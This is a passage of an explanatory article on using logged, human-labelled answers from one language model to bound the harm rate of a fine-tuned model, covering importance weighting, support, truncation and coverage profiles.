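# What counts as support and coverage for free-text model outputs

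## Logged answers, a new model and the problem of missing evidence

Off-policy evaluation, a branch of statistics and machine learning, uses records of decisions made under one rule to estimate how another rule would perform. It has established uses in medicine, marketing and recommender systems, where trying a new rule on real people can be expensive or dangerous. With language models, the rule is the model and the records are prompts and answers that people have graded. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) ask whether feedback on one model's responses could be used to evaluate another model, since human feedback is expensive.

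Suppose a company runs a health assistant. It collects users' prompts and the assistant's answers, and reviewers label each answer's harm from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The company then fine-tunes the assistant, training it further on a smaller body of text, and wants to know how often the new version will give harmful advice. The prompts, answers and harm labels form the log. The model that wrote the answers is the logging model, and the fine-tuned version is the target model. A model's harm rate is the expected harm label of its answers over a stated distribution of prompts.

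Assuming the new model has the old one's harm rate would be unsafe. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 high-risk medical queries. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of the queries, compared with 61.2% for a medical fine-tune called UltraMedical and 4.8% for another medical fine-tune. The choice of prompts matters too. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a consistent safety improvement for UltraMedical, although the two studies may have used different versions of it.

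A model's average risk score can stay stable while the kind of harm changes. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, scored answers to 200 patient questions on a risk scale from 0 to 5. Mistral-7B averaged 1.43 and its medical counterpart BioMistral-7B averaged 1.41, but BioMistral scored lower on risky mentions of high-alert medicines and higher on overconfident assertions. A log of Mistral's answers would therefore contain relatively few labelled examples of overconfident assertions, the fault that was more serious in BioMistral.

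### Reweighting the labels

Write x for a prompt, y for an answer and h(x, y) for the harm label. Let p₀(y | x) be the probability that the logging model gives answer y to prompt x, and p(y | x) the same probability for the target model. The target model's harm rate is then

H = average over prompts x of Σ p(y | x) · h(x, y),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, use the same setup with a general evaluation score in place of harm, and they assume that both models receive prompts from one distribution. Without that assumption, a change in what users ask would add a separate error.

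For a given prompt x, a model's support is the set of outputs y to which it gives probability above zero. An output's density ratio, also called its importance weight, is its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the logging model, or p(y | x) / p₀(y | x).

A toy problem shows what the ratio is for. A user says they forgot last night's blood-pressure tablet and asks what to do, and only three answers are possible.

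| Answer | Harm label | Logging model | Target model | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Don't double up; check the leaflet." | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| B. "Take it now." | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| C. "Take two tonight." | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 |

A log of 1,000 answers would contain about 700 of A, 200 of B and 100 of C. The plain average of the labels is (200 × 0.5 + 100 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.20, which is the logging model's harm rate. Multiplying each label by the density ratio of its answer before averaging gives the target model's rate, (200 × 1.5 × 0.5 + 100 × 3 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.45, without running the target model or labeling any of its answers. Calculating the rate directly from the table gives the same result, 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.45.

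The method works because answer y appears in the log with frequency p₀, and multiplying p₀ by p / p₀ leaves p. Statisticians call it importance weighting or inverse propensity scoring. It is attractive, as Bhargava and colleagues note, because it only changes how much each existing label counts and needs no theory of what makes an answer good or bad.

Now suppose that the logging model never gives answer C and splits its answers 0.75 to A and 0.25 to B, while the target model is unchanged. The density ratio of B is now 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.2, and the reweighted average is 250 × 1.2 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.15, but the true harm rate is still 0.45. The missing 0.30 is the target model's probability of giving answer C times C's harm. If C were harmless, the true rate would be 0.15 and the log would look the same. More entries would not help, because *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating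 Policies* (2022) notes that log data "contain no information about the reward from actions never chosen".

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that reweighting is correct on average if the logging rule has full support, meaning that it gives probability above zero to everything the target rule might do. Otherwise the estimate omits the expected reward of the unsupported actions, however large the log. When the quantity is harm, this omission always makes the new model look safer than it is, because an answer that never occurred contributes zero. In their example, rewards lie between −1 and 0, which are harm labels with the sign reversed. A good target rule has an expected harm of 0.1 and a bad one 0.7. If the bad rule puts a probability of 0.6 on actions that never appear in the log, and all of these are fully harmful, its estimated harm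 falls to 0.1, the same as the good rule's.

Full support removes this systematic error, but a particular log can still be uninformative. If the logging model gives answer C with probability 0.001, the density ratio of C is 300. A log of 1,000 answers then has about a 37% chance of containing no C, in which case the estimate stays near 0.15. With one C the estimate is about 0.45, and with two it is about 0.75. These estimates average out to the truth over many logs, but a company with only one log can get an estimate far from the truth.

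### What the log identifies, and the worst case for the rest

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, deal with the gap by splitting the value of the new rule in two. Applied to harm, the split is

H = harm from covered answers + harm from uncovered answers.

Reweighting recovers the first part, given known density ratios and enough data of the kind in the log, so that part is identified. The second part is not identified, because very different values of it are compatible with the same log.

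Something remains to be said about the second part even so, because a harm label cannot exceed 1. Let the uncovered share U be the fraction of the target model's outputs that the log does not cover. The harm from those outputs lies between 0, if all are harmless, and U, if all are fully harmful. Hence

identified part ≤ H ≤ identified part + U.

In the second version of the toy problem, the identified part is 0.15 and U is 0.30, so the harm rate lies between 0.15 and 0.45. These limits are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. The width of the interval equals U, the uncovered share. More data from the same logging model reduces the sampling error at each end but does not narrow the gap between them. Narrowing the gap requires new evidence or an extra assumption about the missing labels, such as the one Khan and colleagues mainly study, that expected outcomes change only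 gradually between similar cases.

The upper end is the pessimistic estimate: an upper bound on harm or, equivalently, a lower bound on safety, if safety means 1 − H. Much of the off-policy literature measures reward instead of harm, so it looks for pessimistic lower bounds by the same reasoning. A company that requires a harm rate below 5% before release cannot show that a model meets this requirement if the uncovered share is 6%, even if every answer in the log was harmless.

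Other estimates fill the gap with less cautious values, sometimes implicitly. Sachdeva and colleagues describe an estimator that adds a guessed reward for each unsupported action. A guess of 1 for the harm of answer C gives the worst-case figure of 0.45, and a guess of 0 gives the plain reweighting figure of 0.15. A common variant, self-normalised importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of log entries. In the toy problem the weights average 0.70, so the result is 0.15 / 0.70, about 0.21. This amounts to assuming that uncovered answers are, on average, as harmful as covered ones. Fine-tuning can introduce a new kind of fault, so that assumption is a poor default for a safety claim.

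The uncovered share can be small when the choices are few. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, reweighted logs from a real health coach, with seven users and 280 rated turns. They evaluated which of three tools to use, if any, and whether to reply concisely or in detail, which makes eight combinations. For the policy of always using a tool, they drew the type of tool from the mix already in the log so that the policy would overlap with the one that produced the log. They also kept the text generator frozen, so the wording of the answers never entered the density ratio, whereas the wording is what changes in the fine-tuned health assistant.

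### Other meanings of "coverage"

Coverage of outputs, the sense that matters for the worst-case bound, is the fraction of the target model's answers for which the log contains evidence. Statisticians also use "coverage" for the proportion of repeated samples in which a confidence interval contains the true value. Coverage in this second sense can be high even when the log lacks evidence for some answers. Khan and colleagues tested their intervals on a dataset in which the logging rule never took some of the actions open to the target rule. With samples of 10,000, the worst-case intervals contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 99.2% of runs because they were wide enough to allow for the missing evidence.

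Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use "coverage" in both senses in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. Their uncorrected 95% confidence intervals, calculated from an AI judge's raw scores, contained the true value in none of 50 runs, so interval coverage was 0%. They also measured the share of the log that fell among answers typical of the target model, which was between 19% and 49% for models that differed meaningfully from the logging model. Correcting the intervals requires calibrating the judge and allowing for the uncertainty of that calibration, but this does not add the missing answers to the log.

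Benchmark designers use "coverage" to mean the range of topics. The benchmark of Li and colleagues has ten risk categories with 110 queries in each, so it covers prompts broadly and evenly. They gave every model the same queries, yet the rate of unsafe responses ranged from 0.2% to 62.7%. A log can therefore include every topic of interest and still contain hardly any of the answers a new model would give.

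### Three situations of access to the target model

How much of the bound anyone can calculate depends on their access to the target model. The easiest case is a company that hosts the model and can both sample answers and read their probabilities. To score a logged answer, it uses a procedure called teacher forcing: it feeds the prompt and answer into the model, reads the probability of each successive token (a word or piece of a word) and multiplies these together. The company also needs the answer's probability under the logging model, either from stored weights or from a record made at the time. It can then calculate the density ratio and, from that, the identified part. The average density ratio over the log estimates the covered share, as the 0.70 in the toy problem did, though rare answers with large ratios can make that average unstable too.

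Many evaluators can obtain only samples, as closed models increasingly withhold token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models never returned them, Google's Gemini stopped with version 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found them at 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models. Even where token probabilities are available, they may not help with a log. Scoring a logged answer requires probabilities for text the user supplies, and *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) points out that some closed services give them only for text the model generates.

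An evaluator who has only samples can still estimate the uncovered share by counting how many of the target model's answers lack a counterpart in the log, once "counterpart" has been defined. The identified part is harder to estimate. One option is to train a predictor of harm on the log and apply it to the new answers. This needs no probabilities, but Bhargava and colleagues warn that it may perform poorly when the predictor is biased. Xiang and colleagues instead give more weight to labelled answers that are close in meaning to the target model's answers. Both methods rely on an assumption about resemblance instead of a calculation with probabilities. The evaluator should also record the model's date and version, because Chauvin and colleagues detected likely changes in models that providers were already serving.

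The third situation arises before the fine-tuning has happened, for instance when a developer wants to promise in advance that any later version will stay below some harm rate. There are no samples and no probabilities, so the claim has to be conditional. If the density ratio of every covered answer is at most N, the identified part is at most N times the logging model's harm rate H₀, and

H ≤ N · H₀ + U.

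In the second toy log, H₀ is 0.125, N is 1.2 and U is 0.30, which again gives 0.45. Only H₀ comes from the log. N and U are limits that the developer promises the trained model will stay within. Sachdeva and colleagues show that one way to make such a promise more credible is to restrict learning to policies that put little probability on unsupported actions. The developer would still have to check that the finished model stayed within the limits.

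## Exact-sequence support and probability ratios

Reweighting gives the right answer on average only if the logging model could have written everything the target model might write. For free text, the most literal version of this requirement is exact-sequence support, meaning that every string the target model can produce has a probability above zero under the logging model. Language models seem to meet this requirement automatically because of how they turn scores into probabilities.

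At each step, a model computes a score z, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token v = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. An exponential is never zero, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, draw this conclusion for every finite completion that the generation rules permit. By this argument, the old health assistant could have written any answer that the fine-tuned version writes, and the uncovered share is zero.

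### Truncation and tokenisation

Deployed models often sample from only part of the softmax distribution. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The sampler gives every other token probability zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. An answer's probability is still the product of its tokens' probabilities at each step, as *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) sets out, so an answer has probability zero if the sampler discards any of its tokens.

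A discarded token is not always very improbable. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) notes that top-p can remove a word with a probability of up to 1 − p. After the prompt "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96. With p set to 0.95, that word alone reaches the threshold, so the sampler drops reasonable continuations such as "was".

The same thing can happen with a dose. Suppose that after "Take", the old assistant gives "one" a probability of 0.96 and "two" 0.04, and the company samples with p = 0.95. The log will never contain "Take two". If fine-tuning moves the probabilities to 0.94 and 0.06, "one" no longer reaches 0.95 on its own, so the new assistant writes "two" 6% of the time. An evaluator who compares the raw softmax probabilities finds a density ratio of 0.06 / 0.04 = 1.5, which looks harmless, but the ratio of the probabilities used for sampling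 is infinite. Evaluators therefore have to compute density ratios from the probabilities after truncation, under the settings in force when the company made the log.

*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often truncation would have blocked a word that a human writer chose. Averaged over five open models, top-k blocked 18.1% of human-chosen tokens at k = 10 and 8.1% at k = 50, while top-p blocked 8.0% at p = 0.9 and 3.9% at p = 0.95. If each token independently had a 3.9% chance of being blocked, only about 2% of 100-token human passages could be generated. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that exclusions can depend on one another, so the rate per token does not determine the rate per passage. Their figures are also for human text, and a fine-tuned model probably stays closer to the logging model's most probable words than a human does. The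 risk of blocked tokens is greater when the fine-tuning data are human-written.

A temperature above zero flattens or sharpens the probabilities but removes no token. At zero, the model always takes the top-ranked token. But Garcés Arias and colleagues note that default settings can add truncation that the user did not ask for. A log that records only "temperature 0.7" may therefore not be enough to determine the support.

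Tokenisation causes a smaller problem, because a model can generate the same string from different token sequences. GPT-2's tokeniser has a single token for "thanks", but the model can also spell the word with the tokens "tha", "n" and "ks". *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the short string "Hello, world" has hundreds of encodings. A string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its encodings, but researchers usually score only the canonical encoding, the one the tokeniser produces. Strictly, a string is outside a model's support only if truncation blocks every one of its encodings.

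The shortcut is usually tolerable because the canonical encoding holds most of a string's probability. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) reports that much of the rest belongs to nearly canonical encodings, such as those with one token split in two. Still, an evaluator who re-tokenises stored text gets only an approximate density ratio. If both models share a tokeniser, the evaluator can avoid this approximation by storing the original token sequences and reweighting those. The harm label depends only on the text they spell.

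### Almost every string is unseen

Suppose the company samples without truncation, so exact-sequence support holds. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, sequences of 100 tokens. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) puts modern vocabularies above 100,000 tokens. No log can hold a noticeable fraction of these sequences, but the count exaggerates the problem because nearly all of them are gibberish. A fairer measure is the missing mass, which is the probability that the model's next answer to a prompt is an exact string not yet among its logged answers to that prompt.

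The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews, is the fraction of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. To see why this works, take a string with probability q. The chance that it occurs exactly once in F + 1 draws is (F + 1) · q · (1 − q)^F. Dividing by F + 1 and adding up over all strings gives

Σ q · (1 − q)^F,

which is also the chance that a new draw differs from each of F earlier ones. The expected share of once-only answers among 1,000 draws thus equals the expected missing mass after 999. If a company samples 1,000 answers to one prompt and no two are identical, the estimate is 1: practically all the probability lies on strings that the log lacks. The true missing mass rarely falls far below its expected value. By a bound quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the chance of a shortfall of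 more than 0.04 with 1,000 draws is under 5%.

The estimate needs repeated sampling. With one answer per prompt, it equals 1 by construction, as *Forking* (2026) notes, even if the model always gives the same reply. Many evaluation logs have only one answer per prompt. Stock refusals and one-word answers repeat across samples, so the missing mass can be small for them. For a paragraph of medical advice, the missing mass is likely to be close to 1.

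The uncovered share of a log therefore depends on how "covered" is defined. It is 0 if an answer counts as covered whenever the logging model could have written it, but near 1 if the log must contain the identical string. In the second case, the worst-case bound allows almost any harm rate.

A log can still be useful when it lacks strings the new model could produce. If fine-tuning changed nothing, every density ratio would be 1, and the plain average of 1,000 labels would estimate the new model's harm rate well even if no answer occurred twice. Reweighting estimates an average, so the log doesn't have to contain every string that contributes to it. But the estimate is reliable only if no small, rarely sampled group of strings carries much of the target model's probability, which depends on the size of the density ratios.

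### Density ratios over long answers

The density ratio of an answer is the product of the ratios of its tokens. If the target model makes each token 5% more likely than the logging model does, the ratio after 200 tokens is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,300. If it makes each token 5% less likely, the ratio is about 0.00004. Differences that are hard to notice at any single token therefore determine, over a whole answer, whether the log contains relevant evidence.

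Density ratios average 1 under the logging model, so large ones must be rare in the log. Answers with a ratio of at least 17,300 have a combined probability of at most 1 in 17,300 under the logging model, even if they make up most of what the target model writes. A log of 1,000 answers will most likely contain none of them, so the reweighted harm rate will be too low.

A common summary of this problem is the effective sample size, which *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) interprets as the number of independent draws from the target that would be as informative as the weighted log. With weights w, the usual formula is

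effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

The effective sample size equals the size of the log when all the weights are equal, and is about 1 when a single weight dominates. In the toy problem about the forgotten tablet, each of the 1,000 logged answers has a weight of 0.57, 1.5 or 3, and the effective sample size is about 633.

The effective sample size formula is a poor test of coverage. In the second version of the toy problem, where answer C is missing from the log, it gives 855, which is higher than before because the answers that would have had extreme weights are absent. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the formula's derivation and concludes that it rests on so many assumptions and approximations that the formula is hard to consider even a reasonable approximation. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) also notes that the formula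 ignores the function being averaged, here the harm label, and is unreliable when the weights have a very heavy tail.

In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove how large the log must be. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average natural logarithm of the density ratio over the target model's own answers. When the logarithm of the ratio is usually close to its average, a log of roughly exp(D) entries is both necessary and sufficient. For 200-token answers with a typical ratio of 1.05 per token on the target model's answers, D is 200 × ln 1.05, or 9.8, and the log needs about 17,300 entries. This is feasible, but the required size grows exponentially with answer length, so 400-token answers would need about 300 million entries.

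One of their examples is easy to adapt to text. Suppose each answer has 100 points at which the logging model is equally likely to use either of two wordings, while the target model uses the first with probability 0.7. Then D is about 8.2 and exp(D) is about 3,700. But the log ratio varies by about 3.9 from answer to answer, so the number of samples actually needed could be some fifty times larger or smaller. Chatterjee and Diaconis calculated the standard error estimated from the data for samples of up to a million. It stayed fairly small throughout, falsely suggesting that the estimate had settled, because an analyst can't detect the large weights from a sample that contains none of them.

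They propose monitoring the largest weight's share of the total weight, but they also give a case where this fails. Suppose the logging model chooses evenly among a million answers, while the target model gives half its probability to one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the others. A log of 1,000 answers will almost certainly miss that one answer. All the logged weights are then about 0.5, so no weight dominates and the diagnostic misses the problem. The average weight, which estimates the covered share, is a better check here because it is about 0.5 instead of 1.

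Rare harm makes the requirement stricter, because an error of one percentage point matters far more when the harm rate is 1% than when it is 30%. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give the exact condition for estimating a rare event's probability with small relative error. The density ratio of a harmful answer, divided by the target model's harm rate and by the number of log entries, must tend to zero for practically all the harmful answers the target model gives. If the harm rate is 1% and harmful answers have a density ratio of 5, the log must have many more than 5 / 0.01 = 500 entries, because such answers have a probability of 0.2% under the logging model and 500 entries contain only one of them on average. Beh and colleagues also show that when the event is far rarer in the logged distribution than in the target, there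 are sample sizes at which sampling the target directly works and reweighting fails, so a log from a very safe model is an inefficient source of evidence about a less safe one.

### The coverage profile

An average such as D can have the same value in very different situations. Ratios may be moderately large for every answer, or close to 1 for 99% of answers and enormous for the rest. If the target model gives 1% of its probability to answers that are impossible under the logging model, D is infinite, even though the log may be good evidence about the other 99%.

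Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a more informative quantity, the coverage profile. In the notation used here it is

Cov(N) = probability that p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ≥ N,

where x is a random prompt and y is the target model's answer to it. Lower values mean better coverage. In the original toy problem, Cov(1) is 0.60, because answers B and C have ratios above 1. Cov(2) is 0.30 and Cov(4) is zero. An impossible answer has an infinite ratio and counts at every N, so the profile takes in the effects of truncation as well.

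Chen and colleagues originally developed the profile to study when a pre-trained model is a good starting point for further training or for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the best. In their setting, p is the distribution of the training data and p₀ is the model trained on it. The density ratio relates to N because a string with a ratio of N turns up about as often in N draws from the logging model as in one draw from the target. Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-N works well when the coverage profile is good and can fail when it is poor.

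The KL divergence D also gives an upper bound on the coverage profile: for N above e (about 2.72), Cov(N) ≤ D / ln(N/e). This bound is often too weak to help. With D at 9.8, it stays above 1, and so rules nothing out, until N reaches about 48,000. In the paper's experiments on a graph reasoning task, D grew in proportion to sequence length, but the coverage profile at the end of training did not depend on length, so long answers do not always mean poor coverage. However, this result concerns a model learning to imitate its training data. A company that fine-tunes an assistant is deliberately moving it away from the logged behaviour, so it would have to measure its own profile.

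Measuring the profile requires probabilities from both models. Chen and colleagues stress that it cannot be estimated in general, because the distribution behind a body of training text is unknown. But the company that hosts both assistants can estimate it by sampling answers from the new one, scoring each under both models and counting how many have a ratio of at least N. This step needs no harm labels.

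### A bound from truncated weights

The profile leads directly to a bound on harm. Write w for the density ratio and split the target model's answers at N:

H = harm from answers with w < N + harm from answers with w ≥ N.

For the first part, reweighting applies: it equals the average over the log of w · h, counting only entries with w below N. For the second part, the worst case for uncovered answers applies: the harm is at most the probability of such answers, which is Cov(N). Hence

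H ≤ (average over the log of w · h for entries with w < N) + Cov(N).

For this bound, an answer is in effect covered if its density ratio is below N, and Cov(N) is the uncovered share U. The bound requires no assumption about which answers are harmful or whether similar answers have similar labels. In the toy problem with N = 2, the reweighted part is 0.15 and Cov(2) is 0.30, so the bound is 0.45 whether or not answer C, whose ratio is above the threshold, is harmful.

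The evaluator can tighten the bound by capping large weights at N, instead of dropping those entries, and applying the worst case only to the excess. With N = 2 and a harmless C, 0.20 of C's probability then counts as evidence of safety and the worst case applies to only 0.10, so the bound falls to 0.25. The rest of this discussion uses the simpler version, which drops entries with large weights.

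A small N throws away evidence and makes Cov(N) large, but raising N admits heavier weights, and a handful of log entries can then determine the result. For a log of n independent entries, the standard error of the reweighted part is at most √(N · H / n), because each term w · h is below N and its average is at most H.

Suppose the log has 100,000 entries, the true harm rate is 2%, and the natural logarithm of the density ratio follows a normal distribution with D = 2. For answers of 200 tokens, the typical ratio per token is then only 1.01.

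| N | Cov(N) | Two standard errors, at most | Total added to the harm estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.0% | 0.3% | 44.3% |
| 100 | 9.6% | 0.9% | 10.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 8.9% | 9.0% |

The best of these choices is N = 1,000, a hundredth of the log's size, which is consistent with Beh and colleagues' condition that density ratios be small compared with n. Even with this choice, the allowance for missing and noisy evidence is larger than the harm rate, so the company could not demonstrate a harm rate below 5%. If the typical ratio per token were 1.05 instead of 1.01, 74% of the target model's answers would have ratios above 1,000 by the same calculation, and the bound would be almost useless.

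The evaluator should choose N before looking at the harm labels. Trying several values and reporting the lowest bound would favour whichever value happened to exclude some harmful entries, unless the confidence level were adjusted for the search. The evaluator should also estimate Cov(N) from fresh answers rather than from the log. The estimate from the log is 1 minus the average of the weights below N, but with N = 1,000 and 100,000 entries its standard error could be as large as 10 percentage points. Scoring 1,000 fresh answers from the target model would reduce the standard error to about 0.3 points when the true Cov(N) is 0.7%.

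### Coverage of the final answer only

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the user sees only the final answer and the harm label depends only on that answer, two lines of reasoning that reach the same answer need not count as different outputs. Chen and colleagues define an answer-level coverage profile for this case. It replaces the probability of the whole sequence with the probability of the final answer, summed over all the reasoning that could lead to it.

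The answer-level profile is often much lower, because differences in how the models phrase their reasoning no longer multiply together. It can still be higher than the full-sequence profile at some values of N, although Chen and colleagues state that it never can. Suppose that the target model gives a certain piece of advice half the time and the logging model gives it a tenth of the time, so that the answer-level ratio is 5. Two lines of reasoning lead to this advice. Each has a probability of 0.25 under the target model, and they have probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02 under the logging model, for ratios of about 3.1 and 12.5. At N = 5, the answer-level profile is 0.50 and the full-sequence profile is 0.25. However, the answer-level profile at N is at most twice the full-sequence profile at N/2, because lines of reasoning with ratios below N/2 can account for no more than half of the target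 probability of an answer whose ratio is N or more.

An evaluator has to estimate the answer-level ratio by sampling, because nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible lines of reasoning. The original difficulty returns when final answers are themselves paragraphs, because two paragraphs with the same advice in different words still count as different answers. Chen and colleagues leave to future work "semantic" notions of coverage, which could treat the two as one answer.

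### Support at a finite sampling budget

The gap between possible and observable outputs also appears in experiments on fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for solving problems whose answers can be checked automatically. They asked whether this training gives a model new abilities or mainly makes existing ones more reliable. Since the softmax makes every solution possible in principle, they replaced exact support with empirical support, which includes a question if at least one of n sampled answers passes the check. If a single answer passes with probability s, the question enters the empirical support with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, so successes much rarer than 1 in n usually go unseen.

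The design compares a model before and after training on the same questions, with the same number of samples and the same decoding settings (temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95). Each question falls into one of four groups: both models solve it, only the trained one does, only the original does, or neither does. For ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model with unusually long reinforcement training, the comparison used 1,024 to 8,192 samples per question on the main benchmarks. Both models solved 2,388 questions and neither solved 793. The trained model solved 48 questions that the original did not, and failed 175 that the original solved.

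These losses came with better performance on the first attempt. On the leg_counting puzzle, a ProRL model solved 28% of questions with one attempt, and its base model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 40% and ProRL only 30%. Training had made ProRL's usual solutions far more probable and others too rare to observe. Peng and colleagues describe a mechanism that fits this pattern, in which such training concentrates probability on the top-ranked token at each step and makes plausible alternatives less likely.

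The 175 lost questions leave no gap in a log from the original model, because they involve behaviour that the original model shows and the trained one does not. The 48 gained questions can leave gaps, but they make up only 2% of the questions that the trained model solved.

That figure depends on the very large number of samples. On one graph-colouring task, the trained model solved 88% of questions at the first attempt, while the original model solved none with one or two attempts and 90% with 4,096. Wu and colleagues do not count most of these questions as gains, since the original model solves them eventually. But an ordinary log, with one or two of the original model's answers per prompt, would contain no correct answers to these questions, even though the trained model usually solves them at the first attempt.

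The type of fine-tuning also matters. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset using supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given solutions, and separately using DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. With 256 samples per question, supervised fine-tuning gained at least as many questions as it lost on all six benchmarks, whereas DAPO lost more than it gained on four. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the supervised model gained 28 questions and lost 18, while the DAPO model gained 12 and lost 34. Newly solved questions made up 15% of the supervised model's successes and 8% of the DAPO model's. The fine-tuned health assistant, which learned from additional text, resembles the supervised case, where more of the new model's behaviour lies outside what the old model was observed to do.

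In theory, reinforcement learning should produce smaller density ratios. Wu and colleagues analyse an idealised version that rewards correct answers and penalises distance from the original model. It multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor. If the original model is right with probability c, that factor is at most 1/c, however long the answers are. For a model that was right 10% of the time, no density ratio would exceed 10, compared with the 17,300 that came from multiplying small changes at each token. But the idealised update can never make a correct solution rarer, so the losses of correct solutions in the experiments suggest that real training does not follow it closely. An evaluator should therefore measure the ratios instead of relying on the 1/c limit.

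All these experiments measure verified successes on reasoning tasks, not harm, and they do not show how often fine-tuning introduces a new kind of dangerous advice. Wu and colleagues add that membership in the empirical support varies from one set of samples to another, and that at large sampling budgets even rare mistakes by the checker can affect the counts. Their statistical point also applies to harm. If none of 8,192 independent answers to one prompt is harmful, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful answers is about 0.037%, the same as the limit on the success rate when none succeeds. A target model with a density ratio of 1,000 on the harmful answers could then give them up to 37% of the time.

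## Counting similar outputs as covered

A log lacks nearly every exact string that the new assistant will write, but many of the missing strings differ from logged ones only in wording. A harmless logged answer that reads "Don't double up; check the leaflet" seems to be evidence about "Check the leaflet and do not take a double dose" as well. An evaluator can therefore group similar answers and check whether the log covers each group instead of each string. This makes the uncovered share much smaller, but it requires an assumption about harm that reweighting exact strings does not need.

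### Classes, balls and kernels

The simplest grouping is a partition, which puts every answer in exactly one class. If answers end in a number or a choice, all answers with the same final result can form a class. For longer answers, a common criterion is mutual entailment, which groups two answers together if each logically implies the other. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) gives the example of "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" as replies to the same question. Its test uses a model trained to recognise entailment and requires the predicted probability of entailment to be above a set threshold.

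The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its strings. The density ratio of a class is its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the logging model. An output counts as covered if the log contains an answer to the same prompt that is labelled and belongs to the same class. A looser definition of coverage requires only that the logging model assign the class a probability above zero.

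Grouping similar outputs can greatly reduce the missing mass. Suppose 1,000 sampled answers to one prompt are all different strings but fall into twelve classes, two of which occur once. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 1 for strings and 0.002 for classes. An evaluator without access to string probabilities can estimate class probabilities by counting the samples in each class. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) uses both counts and summed string probabilities, and one of its estimators allows for classes missing from the sample.

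Equivalence is transitive, so if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) notes that an automatic entailment test sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so there is strictly no unique set of classes, but the paper reports no noticeable problem in practice. A problem could arise with doses, for example. If the test accepts "about 50 mg" with "about 60 mg", then 60 with 70, and so on, a method that joins all linked answers will put 50 mg and 100 mg in one class. A method that compares each new answer with one representative of every class avoids long chains, but its classes can depend on the order of the answers.

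*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares automatic groupings of GPT-4o-mini's answers with classes assigned by a human rater. Two entailment methods and one based on embedding distance scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on three measures of agreement, where 1 is a perfect match. Errors of this size may be tolerable for measuring a model's uncertainty, which is what these methods are for. They are more worrying when the harm rate of interest is 1%, because a few harmful answers misplaced in a large harmless class can make up the entire 1%.

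A second approach uses the distance between answers and needs no classes. An embedding model turns each answer, usually together with its prompt, into a vector. An answer from the target model counts as covered if at least one logged answer lies within a fixed distance of it. The share of logged answers within that distance also indicates how much nearby evidence there is.

Two evaluators using slightly different radii could report very different uncovered shares from the same log. Xiang and colleagues found that in embeddings of data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' responses, the share of logged answers inside a ball grew roughly as the 24th power of its radius. At that rate, a ball with a 10% smaller radius contains only about 8% as many logged answers, since 0.9²⁴ is about 0.08.

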